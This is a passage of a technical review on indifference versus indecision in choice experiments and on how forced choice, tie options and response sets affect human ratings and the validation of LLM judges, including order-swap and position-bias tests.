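1. Offer both holidays at the same price, along with the answer "I can't choose". The person picks that answer.
2. Add £5 in cash to the mountain holiday and ask again. An indifferent person takes the mountains, because the holidays were equally good and one now comes with £5.
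3. Move the £5 to the seaside holiday and ask again. An indifferent person now takes the sea.
4. Compare the last two answers. Someone who still cannot choose either time was not indifferent. Someone who picks the mountains both times has a preference for the mountains worth more than £5.

The reasoning relies only on consistency. If A is as good as B, and A with a bonus is better than A alone, then A with a bonus is better than B.

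The test also works, though less cleanly, when people have to choose. An undecided person might pick the mountains when the bonus is on the sea, and the sea when the bonus is on the mountains. No complete and stable ranking allows this, because each holiday without the bonus would have to be at least as good as the other one with it. Someone who picks at random will show this pattern only a quarter of the time, and a careless mistake can also produce it, so the researcher needs to ask several such questions. The bonus must also be large enough to matter, because a person who doesn't care about a £5 bonus on an expensive holiday will look undecided when they are indifferent.

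Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, applied this logic to choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money. Participants could choose immediately or postpone the choice to a later session in exchange for a slightly less attractive reward. An indifferent person has no reason to accept a worse reward for the delay, because either option will do. Enough participants postponed for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

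In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object that this conclusion assumes a link between being undecided and wanting to keep one's options open. A person with a complete ranking might also pay to wait if they expect to learn something or to be in a different mood next week.

### Pressing "indifferent" without being indifferent

In Cettolin and Riedl's test, which does not involve waiting, participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if the ball drawn from the chosen urn was their colour. They knew the mixture in urn A, which went from all winning balls to none over 21 questions, in steps of five balls. Urn B always held the same unknown mixture. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

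Each step changes urn A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, worth 75 cents on average, and so serves as the small bonus. Someone who thinks urn B has a 45% chance of winning may be indifferent when urn A also offers 45%, but should prefer A when it offers 50% and B when A offers 40%. Standard theories therefore predict that people press the button at most once. But someone who can narrow urn B's chance only to between 33% and 47% might press it when urn A offers 35%, 40% and 45%.

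| Alternative to urn A | Participants analysed | Pressed "indifferent" more than once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 of 55 | 48% |
| €7.50 for certain | 40 of 50 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 of 53 | about 60% |

The second experiment controlled for mistakes and for ignoring small differences. If either had led people to press the button repeatedly, they should have done the same when comparing urn A with a certain €7.50, but few did. The third experiment raised the prize for urn B by a third, which should move the undecided range upwards. A person with the range above would now be undecided from 45% to 60%. As predicted, significantly more people pressed the button when urn A's chance was 55% or 60%.

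These samples are small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl removed people who made an obviously bad choice, such as choosing the unknown urn over a guaranteed prize. They excluded 20 of the 55 participants in the first experiment, although including them gave qualitatively the same result.

Another explanation is that some people like to let chance decide. Cettolin and Riedl added an experiment to the published version of the research, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), to separate this taste from incomplete preferences. About half of all participants made choices that broke the standard predictions. Of these, about half behaved as if they could not rank the urns, about a third behaved as if they enjoyed randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Only about a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear signs of incomplete preferences.

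The two explanations may also overlap, since tossing a coin is a sensible way to choose when you can't decide. *Difficult Decisions*, which uses another paid test for incomplete preferences, reports that people who show signs of them are also more likely to randomise deliberately.

The button's wording referred to indifference, but many people pressed it over a range of questions, and they could not have been indifferent on all of them. Ties in rating data may be ambiguous in the same way, since a rater who presses "about the same" may mean that the comparison is too hard.

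### Does forcing make people contradict themselves?

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of forced and free choice. They showed students all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in features and brand. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed lost £1 of their payment in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

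A participant who was merely indifferent would do best to pick any headset and stick with it. In the working-paper version, *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (2014, revised 2020), about 35% of those who could postpone did so at least once, and those who did postponed on nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before the final choice, so they might have been paying for information. The second experiment removed that opportunity, and people postponed about as often.

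The main outcome was whether people contradicted themselves, for example by picking headset A from one menu and headset B from another when both menus included both headsets.

| Measure | Forced to choose | Could postpone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 128 | 154 |
| Never contradicted themselves | 57% | 71% |
| Same, minus the rate expected from random choices | 57% | 63% |
| Most decisive third, never contradicted themselves | 69% | 71% |
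| Most indecisive third, never contradicted themselves | 46% | 76% |

A gap as large as the one between 57% and 71% would occur by chance alone about 2% of the time. The gap was 14 points in each experiment, but neither experiment on its own reached the usual standard of significance.

Some of the gap arises because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share who were consistent by luck. Random choices are almost never consistent across all 26 menus, but they fairly often are across a handful. The correction reduces the gap from 14 points to 6, and the smaller gap is a better estimate of how forcing affected the quality of the choices.

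The last two rows come from a personality questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding". Decisive people were about equally consistent whether or not they could postpone, while indecisive people contradicted themselves much more often when they had to choose. This would be expected if forced answers are unreliable only when the person cannot decide. However, only 50 indecisive people had to choose and only 45 could postpone, and the figures are not corrected for the number of choices.

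Two other findings favour forced choice. The published version reports some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent as the experiment went on, so having to answer may have helped them work out what they wanted. A third experiment, which used 15 pairs of money lotteries instead of headsets, found few contradictions in either group and no significant difference between the groups.

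### Letting people pick more than one

In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021), 282 participants saw 50 menus of gift-card bundles and ticked every bundle they wanted to choose, much like giving a response set. One group had to tick at least one bundle, and the other could also postpone choosing for a small fee.

The payment rules gave participants a reason to tick honestly. At the end, the researchers drew a menu. Participants who had ticked only some of its bundles could take any one of those and keep their full cash payment, but they lost some of the cash if they switched to a bundle they had not ticked, so leaving out a good one could cost them money. Those who had ticked every bundle received one at random, so they risked getting a bad one.

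Gerasimou uses a vote to illustrate the value of allowing multiple answers. Anna prefers planting trees to building a playground, while Basel and Cora like both equally. If each person may name only one project and Basel and Cora both name the playground, it wins by two votes to one, even though no one prefers it and Anna is worse off. This happens a quarter of the time if Basel and Cora each flip a coin. If they can tick both projects, the trees win by three votes to two. A majority vote over forced labels can likewise select a label that no one prefers.

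Letting people pick more than one option can also help separate indifference from indecision. Some people choose only if one or more options are at least as good as everything else on the menu. When they tick two bundles, they are indifferent between them, and when they postpone, they are undecided. Others tick every option that no other option beats, so they tick both bundles whether they are indifferent or undecided. Menus that include a third bundle can then reveal the difference, as in the small-bonus test. If two bundles are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other. If the person can't compare them, a slightly improved version of the first may beat the original without beating the second.

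About 35% of participants behaved approximately as if they had a complete ranking, and 21% as if they had an incomplete one. For nearly two thirds of the second group, Gerasimou could distinguish the pairs they were indifferent between from the pairs they couldn't compare. The other 44% of participants did not fit any of the three models closely.

As in the headset experiments, people who could postpone were significantly more consistent. People who took longer on average were less consistent, whichever group they were in. Response times might therefore help an evaluator find undecided raters even when the form has no option for indecision, although a slow rater could also be reading carefully.

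### Choosing who gets a kidney

People who face a moral dilemma may be undecided for different reasons than people making low-stakes choices between headsets or gift cards. In 2021 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues studied indecision in an online survey about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They compared several explanations of when people decline to choose, including that the patients seem too similar in merit, that neither has a strong enough claim, and that both have very strong claims. Flanigan and Si later adapted some of the explanations for their model of conflict and indifference. One "undecided" answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different patterns across many pairs. For example, people should be undecided between two patients with equally weak claims under the second explanation but not under the third.

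In 2025, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested how stable such choices are by asking more than 400 people to compare hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions. Some comparisons were repeated, and on average people changed their answer to these about 6–20% of the time. Two coin flips agree half the time, so if every change came from a coin flip, people would have been flipping coins on about 12–40% of the comparisons.

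Weak preferences could also produce these changes. A person who picks patient A 70% of the time does prefer A, but will give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time. Others may have changed their minds after thinking about the question. Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention another possibility, from lottery experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva. People in those experiments who faced the same question several times deliberately varied their answers, and often paid a small fee to let chance decide. Repeating a question can therefore show that an answer is unstable, but researchers need to ask people to find out why it changed.

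### Applying the findings to raters of AI outputs

None of these experiments used people who rate AI outputs, and the closest evidence is mixed. Krosnick's conditions for satisficing describe a rating job well, since comparing two long replies is hard and many raters are paid by the item. A tie button would let a rater skip the comparison. In the headset experiments, postponing cost money, so people had a reason to do it only when they needed to. We should therefore expect raters to use a free tie button more often than the headset buyers postponed, including when they only want to avoid the effort of comparing.

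An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking a follow-up question when someone presses the button, instead of charging them money. In lottery experiments by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, participants reported whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Those who were unsure over a range of amounts then gave a best estimate of the point at which they would switch. A rating form could similarly follow "I can't decide" with "Which way do you lean?" This would keep the weak information that forced choice would have collected and label it as weak, and pressing the button would save much less time.

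Raters also judge replies on other people's behalf, guessing what a user would want or applying someone else's guidelines, whereas headset buyers have to live with their own choices. Rating might therefore produce less inner conflict, but more indifference and more uncertainty about the criterion. Economists can check headset choices only for consistency, because there is no correct headset. Consistency is an incomplete measure of a rater's work because a reply about tax law, for example, can be wrong, and a rater who always prefers the longer reply would be consistent but often mistaken.

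The small-bonus test would be easy to adapt. If a rater calls the two replies about cancelling a gym membership a tie, one with short instructions and one that adds a draft letter, an experimenter could correct a small typo in the short reply and ask again, then correct one in the long reply instead. An indifferent rater should prefer whichever reply was corrected. A rater who is torn between brevity and completeness will probably still call them a tie. The test works only if the rater notices the typo and cares about it, just as the holidaymaker has to care about £5.

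A direct test of forced choice would randomly assign raters to forms with or without a tie button and show both groups the same pairs of replies. If forced raters settle ties by picking the longer reply, longer replies should win more often in the forced group, with each tie in the other group counted as half a win. If 18% of comparisons are ties, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and forced raters give 70% of them to the longer reply instead of half, the longer reply's overall share of wins would rise by only 3.6 percentage points. A study would need about 3,700 independent judgements in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that change. The change could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models if one of them usually writes longer replies.

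## How forced choice affects the validation of LLM judges

Before an LLM judge replaces human raters, evaluators compare its ratings with the raters' own. If the raters had to choose one answer even when they found both reasonable, the comparison partly measures whether the judge breaks ties the way they do.

### From several ratings to one score

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of items on which the judge matches the majority label. It can make a poor judge look good when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 chatbot replies are labeled "not toxic", a judge that always answers "not toxic" has a hit rate of 90%. Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α correct for the agreement expected by chance. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, and this judge would score about 0.

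Majority voting discards information about how the raters split. An evaluator can keep it by running the judge several times and comparing the split of its answers with the split of the human answers. But this comparison cannot show whether a rater who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", because raters could choose only one answer.

### From reasonable answers to forced answers

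Guerdan and colleagues model this missing step in the published version of their research, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Each rater first decides which answers are reasonable, which gives a response set, and then picks one answer from it. For a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets, and a matrix gives the chance of each forced answer:

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Chance of answering "yes" | Chance of answering "no" |
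| --- | --- | --- |
| Only "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| Only "no" | 0 | 1 |
| Both | f | 1 − f |

The number f describes how raters break ties. If y is the share of raters who accept only "yes" and b is the share who accept both, the forced "yes" share is y + fb, while the share who would accept "yes" is y + b. (The full model also has a matrix for careless errors, which this version leaves out.)

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the form or its instructions leave no ties for raters to break in their own way. Otherwise, infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same forced answers. Suppose 30% of raters answer "yes", and the evaluator somehow knows that f is 1/4. All three of these groups would produce that result:

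| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Forced "yes" | Would accept "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 7% | 0% | 93% | 30% | 100% |

The forced "yes" share alone doesn't let the evaluator determine both y, the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, and b, the share who find both answers reasonable. Adding a "Maybe" option for raters who find both reasonable lets the evaluator measure the two shares separately, because each response set then has its own answer.

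### Two judges who break ties differently

Suppose human raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for each of 100 replies. When they have to choose, they give the writer the benefit of the doubt and answer "not toxic". For Judge A, both answers are also reasonable, but it chooses "toxic", the more cautious answer. For Judge B, only "not toxic" is reasonable.

| | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
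| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable answers | Both | Both | Only "not toxic" |
| Forced answer | "Not toxic" | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
| Matches the humans' forced answers | | 0% | 100% |
| Matches the humans' response sets | | 100% | 0% |
| Replies removed if at least half of ratings accept "toxic" | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Judge B gets a perfect score in forced-choice validation, even though it makes the opposite decision from the human raters on every reply when used in this filter.

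Real collections contain many clear items, but tie-breaking can still decide which judge looks better. Suppose 80 of the 100 replies are clear and the humans find both answers reasonable for the other 20. Judge A gets 76 of the clear replies right and Judge C gets 68. Each judge also recognises that the other 20 could go either way, but when forced to choose, Judge C always picks the same answer as the humans and Judge A never does. Judge A therefore matches the humans more often than Judge C when response sets are compared (96 to 88), but less often when forced answers are compared (76 to 88).

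The filter in the table removes 100 replies that people called "not toxic" whenever they had to decide. Whether that is a mistake depends on the filter's purpose. A children's app might remove anything that people could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might remove only what people call toxic when they have to decide. Judge B is the better judge for the forum. Forced-choice validation goes wrong when the evaluator wants a filter suited to the children's app but tests for one suited to the forum.

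### Testing the effect on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks to see how often this changes the choice of judge. The tasks covered properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency, and at least three people had already given each item a forced-choice rating. The researchers asked each model to rate every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt.

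They considered two uses for a judge. In content filtering, the judge decides whether to suppress a reply, and they counted how often its decisions matched those based on human response sets. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of a model's replies have some property, such as toxicity, and they measured the error in that estimate. For each agreement measure, they then picked the judge with the best score and calculated how much worse it performed at each use than the best judge for that use.

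Judges selected using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an example from the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method. The effect varied by task. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, selecting by Cohen's κ led to the same judge as selecting by the prevalence measure. On the fluency of summaries, selecting by a forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

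Models also differed in how they broke ties. Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a model that gave the negative forced answer, such as "not fluent", also included the positive one in its response set. This share, which I call the hidden-yes rate (h), ranged from 10% to 53% across models for fluency. Two judges with identical forced answers could therefore have very different response sets. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may break ties more alike, but the proof about lost information applies to any judge.

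### The human response sets were simulated

The experiments measured response sets for the models but not for people, because the existing datasets contained only forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues filled the gap by assuming a hidden-yes rate for the human raters and repeating the analysis over the range of rates they had measured in the models. If p is the share of people who answered "yes", the simulated share who would accept "yes" is

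p + h(1 − p).

With three raters per item, this gives:

| Forced "yes" answers | Would accept "yes" if h = 0 | If h = 0.3 | If h = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 77% | 83% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

h is the same for every item within a task, which is hard to believe. Few people who call "Have a nice day" harmless would also accept "toxic", but many who call a sarcastic insult harmless would. At h = 0.5, a filter with a 50% cutoff removes every item, including those that all three people called harmless.

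A constant h also means that the simulation never changes the order of the items and only lowers the number of "toxic" votes needed to reach the cutoff. With three raters and a 50% cutoff, an item needs two votes at h = 0 but only one at h = 0.3. The simulated indeterminacy therefore affects the human decisions in the same way as applying a stricter moderation policy to the forced answers. Real response sets could reorder items, since two replies with one "toxic" vote each might differ in whether the other raters nearly agreed or thought the vote absurd.

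The 31% figure is therefore an estimate of how bad the problem could get under these assumptions. Actual losses could be smaller if people find both answers reasonable on only a few items, since most decisions would not change. They could be larger if people break ties in ways that no model does, because the range taken from the models would then be too narrow.

Part of the loss also has a simpler cause. A judge that matched people in one format gave different results in another. The error on fluency arose with h set to zero for people, so their forced answers hid nothing. But the judges' own hidden-yes rates were above zero, and the prevalence estimates used the judges' response sets. Evaluators can avoid this problem by validating a judge with the same prompt and scoring rule that they will use later.

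### Repairing existing data and writing better forms

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "Maybe" or "Tie" option. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets. They then compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, square the differences and average them over the items, with a lower average indicating a better judge.

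An evaluator who already has a large forced-choice dataset can repair it without starting again. The repair takes four steps:

1. Draw about 100 items and collect both a forced answer and a response set for each.
2. Count how often people who answered "no" also ticked "yes", which gives an estimate of h.
3. Use that estimate to convert the rest of the forced answers into approximate response-set shares.
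4. Choose the judge that comes closest to those shares.

In the experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing the true conversion. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because the simulation applied one conversion to every item, as the repair assumes. The estimate of h is also rough. If 60 of 100 people answer "no" and 18 of them also tick "yes", h is 30%, with a 95% range of about 18% to 42%. For a reply that one person in three called toxic, the estimated share who would accept "toxic" then ranges from 45% to 61%, so a filter with a 50% cutoff might or might not flag it. An evaluator could improve the repair by estimating h separately for items with unanimous and divided votes, though this would take more than 100 items.

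In their repository, Guerdan and colleagues also suggest ranking the judges under several assumed levels of indeterminacy, which requires no new ratings. If the same judge wins at every plausible level, the missing response sets don't affect the choice. They advise evaluators who can do neither to compare the full split of human answers with the judge's split instead of using majority labels. For this comparison, they recommend KL divergence in one version of the paper and Jensen–Shannon divergence in the repository, so it is probably wise to check whether both lead to the same choice of judge.

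Another repair is to keep forced choice and add a rule for ties, such as "Answer 'toxic' whenever you think that answer is reasonable, even if 'not toxic' is reasonable too". Everyone who would accept "toxic" then chooses it, so the hidden-yes rate is zero and the share of "toxic" answers is exactly the share the filter requires. The answers still don't show how many people would also have accepted "not toxic", but this filter doesn't use that number. A two-button form with such a rule may be easier for raters than ticking boxes, provided that they remember and follow the rule.

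It is unclear how much extra work response sets involve. The repository suggests that they may be easier than forced choice on simple questions, since raters don't have to struggle to pick one answer, and harder on questions with many options. It also reports that judge rankings remain stable when hurried raters make errors in their response sets. Rankings should remain stable if the errors are random, but probably not if tired raters tick every box, because that would favour judges that do the same.

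### What a direct test would need

A direct test would collect real response sets from people and check whether using them leads to a better choice of LLM judge. One group of raters would pick a single answer for each item, and another would tick every reasonable answer to the same items. Both groups could also answer "I cannot judge this." A smaller group would do both tasks several days apart, to show how people choose among answers they find reasonable and whether they do so differently on clear and borderline items.

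Each item would need more than the usual three raters, since three ratings are too few to distinguish an item that 40% of people would call toxic from one that 60% would. The researchers would use half of the items to choose a judge by each method and the other half to compare the two judges. Suppose one judge makes the right decision on 85% of the test items and the other on 80%, and only one of them is right on 15% of the items. The researchers would need about 630 test items to have a 90% chance of detecting this difference. With ten raters per item in each format, that is 12,600 human ratings for the test half alone.

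The hardest part of comparing the two validation methods is deciding which decisions count as right. Scoring decisions against either response sets or forced answers would favor the method that uses them, so researchers need an independent standard. For example, the people responsible for a platform could review the replies on which the two judges disagree, without knowing which judge made which decision, and say what the platform should have done. No one appears to have run such a test, so the theoretical case against forced-choice validation is much stronger than the evidence about how much harm it does in practice.

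### Leaving ties out of the agreement score

Even when the form includes a tie button, evaluators often calculate agreement without the ties. This raises the agreement score and can change which raters seem to agree best.

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) used LLM judges to compare supportive replies to people in distress. It reports "exact" agreement, in which a tie counts like any other answer, and "directional" agreement, based only on which side won. For comparison, it cites figures for pairs of human raters from an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues.

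| Raters compared | Exact agreement | Directional agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini and humans | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Two humans, from the earlier study | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other when ties are included, but clearly less well when they are excluded. Pairs of LLM judges reached 0.82–0.91 on the directional measure, above the human figure, but judges can agree with each other because they share biases. The human figures also come from a different task, so small differences between the rows mean little.

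Some of the rise in agreement is due to chance, because two raters who answer at random agree a third of the time when there are three equally common answers and half the time when there are two. After a rough correction for chance, GPT-4o mini's agreement with people barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.48, while agreement between people rises from 0.45 to 0.62. In the earlier study, then, much of the disagreement between people was about whether there was a winner, while GPT-4o mini and the human raters more often disagreed about who had won.

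Directional agreement also doesn't show how many comparisons it leaves out. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of replies, and both name a winner on 60. They name the same winner on 51 of these and both call a tie on another 10 pairs. Their exact agreement is 61% and their directional agreement is 85%, but the directional figure leaves out 40 pairs. If both of Han and colleagues' figures describe the same comparisons, directional agreement between GPT-4o mini and people covers at most 86% of them (0.64 / 0.74), because every directional match is also an exact match.

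A judge could raise its directional score by calling a tie whenever it is unsure. If evaluators record a tie when a judge reverses its verdict after they swap the order, dropping these ties also hides the judge's position bias. A directional score is useful for checking whether a judge ranks systems in the right order, but readers need the exact score and the coverage to interpret it.

### When a judge seems to agree with people better than they do

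Some studies report that LLM judges match the human consensus better than individual people match each other, especially on items that people dispute. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features of the usual comparison can produce this result even if the judge is no better than a person.

Pooling human ratings can make an LLM judge look much better than a person when it is no more accurate. Evaluators compare the judge with the median or average of several people's ratings, but compare people with other individuals. Averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual ratings, so the average is easier to agree with. Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus random error, and that the two have equal variance. Any two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50, while a judge with the same amount of error has a correlation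 of 0.65 with the average of six people. A fair comparison correlates each person's ratings with the average of the other five, which also gives 0.65.

Selecting items by disagreement also distorts agreement rates. If we keep only the yes-or-no items on which two particular raters disagree, their agreement with each other is zero by construction. Any third rater must agree with exactly one of them on each item, so its agreement rates with the two average 50%, even if it answers at random.

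He and colleagues reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of code with three raters each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six, and 124 code snippets rated for readability by nine. They divided the items by how closely people agreed and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α. On the 200 most disputed descriptions, GPT-4 seemed much better than people at judging how well the text explained the reason for a change:

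| Comparison on the disputed descriptions | Agreement (α) |
| --- | --- |
| Human raters with each other | 0.40 |
| One human with the median of the other five | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

The fairer comparison shrinks GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, which could be due to chance. When He and colleagues used three of the raters to pick the disputed items and the other three to score the judge, the lead fell to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters instead of a pooled label, but that comparison did not use separate raters for picking and scoring.

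Selection mattered more for the code summaries. On the most disputed ones, GPT-4 Turbo led the human reference by 0.43 for how well a summary covered the code, in both Java and Python. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two to select the items. That rater also led, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same items, scored the same way, GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent superiority was therefore no greater than that of a human rater whose ratings were not used to select the items.

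Across all items, the original judges scored below the human reference on all nine comparisons, though the gap on readability could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. Two systems that combine several AI ratings did better on readability, where they were statistically indistinguishable from people, but fell behind on most other comparisons.

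To rank judges with a single score, He and colleagues propose giving more weight to items on which people agree closely. The most disputed half of the descriptions then receives only 17% of the weight. This reduces the influence of careless ratings, but also of the items where how a judge handles indeterminacy matters most. The method suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a judge gets clear cases right, but it is less suitable for a content filter whose difficult decisions mostly concern borderline replies.

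The comparison by He and colleagues also uses only one rating per person, so it cannot show why people disagreed. If three people give a description 1 out of 4 and three give it 3, they may have firm and opposite standards, or all six may consider anything from 1 to 3 reasonable. A judge that answers 2 would match the median either way, but all six people would reject that rating in the first case and accept it in the second.

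## Giving LLM judges the option of a tie

Researchers can study how a tie option affects an LLM judge without collecting human labels, because inconsistent verdicts cannot all be right. Most of the evidence comes from the order-swap test, which detects such inconsistencies.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Swapping the order of two replies cannot change which is better, so a judge that changes its verdict after the swap must be wrong at least once, whatever the right answer is. If the judge can also answer "tie", the two verdicts can combine in four ways:

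| Verdicts in the two orders | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The same reply wins both times | Consistent winner |
| The same slot wins both times | Reversal |
| One tie and one winner | Mixed verdict |
| Two ties | Consistent tie |

Total disagreement is the share of pairs with a reversal or a mixed verdict. Coverage in this test is the share of pairs with a consistent winner.

A bad judge can still pass a check that it gives the same verdict when it judges each pair twice. A judge that always prefers the longer reply never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always answers "tie". Even a judge that flips a coin each time will name the same winner twice on half of the pairs, on average.

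Repeating a question in the same order is a weaker check on an LLM judge than swapping the two options, because it cannot reveal a preference for one position. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 models which of two arguments was better, with "Tie" as a third answer, and ran all 13,952 comparisons three times. One small model, Olmo2-7B, labeled each pair the same way in all three runs, but it tended to choose whichever argument came second, and the ranking based on its labels had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

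### Reversals between news summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* applies the test to 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four language models summarised each article, giving six pairs per article and 1,200 in all. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers therefore had the models rewrite their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, which reduced the longer summary's share to 57%.

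Each of the four judges compared the summaries in two settings, one with the article before them in the prompt and one with it after. Across these eight settings, the forced-choice reversal rates were 24–53%. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, with each slot favoured equally often. With the article first, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times on 52% of pairs and the second slot both times on only 1%. With the article last, it favoured the second slot. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

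Verdicts that stayed the same when the summaries' order was swapped were more coherent than guesses. The researchers looked at sets of three summaries in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. If the winners were random, a quarter of these sets would contain a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but at most 1.7% did. Forced choice therefore recorded some stable preferences along with the position bias, although a stable preference can itself be a bias.

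### What "Equal" changed on its own

The researchers then repeated the comparisons with "Equal" as a third answer. All figures are percentages of pairs, and rounding affects some totals.

| Judge and position of the article | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, "Equal" offered | Mixed verdicts | Total disagreement, "Equal" offered | Coverage, "Equal" offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
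| GPT-4o mini, first | 28 | 24 | 14 | 38 | 57 |
| GPT-5 mini, first | 27 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, first | 25 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 53 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, last | 46 | 42 | 1 | 43 | 57 |
| GPT-5 mini, last | 49 | 32 | 25 | 57 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, last | 24 | 18 | 13 | 31 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, last | 33 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 69 |

With the tie option, total disagreement rose in six of the eight settings, but reversals between "A" and "B" fell in seven. The total makes the option look worse than it was because it includes changes from "A" to "Equal", which are milder than reversals. Adding a third answer also raises the disagreement expected by chance, from half of the pairs to two thirds for a judge that answers at random.

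If "Equal" removed the unreliable verdicts and kept the reliable ones, the judge should rarely reverse itself on the pairs where it still named a winner both times. With the article first, GPT-5 mini reversed itself on 21% of those pairs, compared with 27% of all pairs under forced choice. Most of the other changes were smaller, and all but one were within the range that the study attributes to changes in wording. The option filtered out some reversals, but it also removed many consistent verdicts, and GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 73% to 48%.

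"Equal" verdicts were not arbitrary, though, because pairs of summaries that a judge called equal in both orders were more alike in content, on average, than pairs for which it named a winner both times. Pairs whose forced-choice verdict reversed when the order was swapped were barely more alike than other pairs. Similar content is only a rough sign of similar quality, since one wrong number can make a summary much worse.

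### An unused option can change the verdict

DeepSeek called a tie in only one of its 4,800 comparisons that allowed one. Yet with the article first, its reversals rose from 53% to 70% of pairs, because it chose the first slot more often (84.5% of verdicts, up from 75.6%).

Random variation is an unlikely explanation. The study measured both kinds of change with the article last. Adding the option changed 13% of DeepSeek's verdicts, while repeating an identical prompt changed about 4%. Random changes would also have moved the reversal rate towards 50%, but it moved further away.

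In Zhang and colleagues' model of position bias, a verdict reverses when the bias towards a slot is stronger than the preference for a reply. The new prompt seems to have strengthened DeepSeek's bias, so position decided more of the close comparisons. DeepSeek's odds of choosing the first slot rose from about 3 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. Davidson's model of ties doesn't allow for this increase, because it assumes that an extra answer leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

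The cause may have been the wording rather than the option itself. The forced-choice prompt required the judge to pick a summary and, if the two were close, to pick the one it marginally preferred. The other prompt replaced this with an instruction to select "Equal" if the judge liked both equally. To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep the advice about close cases in both prompts. Until someone does, an evaluator who adds a tie option should check the remaining verdicts as well as count the ties.

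### Analysing each summary before comparing

The option worked better when the judge wrote an analysis first. In this version, the judge assessed each summary separately against four criteria, without naming a winner:

- consistency with the article
- informativeness
- coherence
- fluency

It then compared the two summaries on each criterion, with both analyses in the prompt. The same analyses were used for both orders of the summaries, so position could affect only the final comparison.

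The researchers tested this step and the tie option separately and together. The table gives the range of total disagreement across the eight settings.

| | No tie option | "Equal" offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No written analysis | 33–82% | 19–61% |
| Written analysis first | 27–63% | 11–36% |

Offering "Equal" alone reduced disagreement in six of the eight settings, and the analysis alone reduced it in five. Using both gave the lowest disagreement in all eight, 44–65% lower than with neither.

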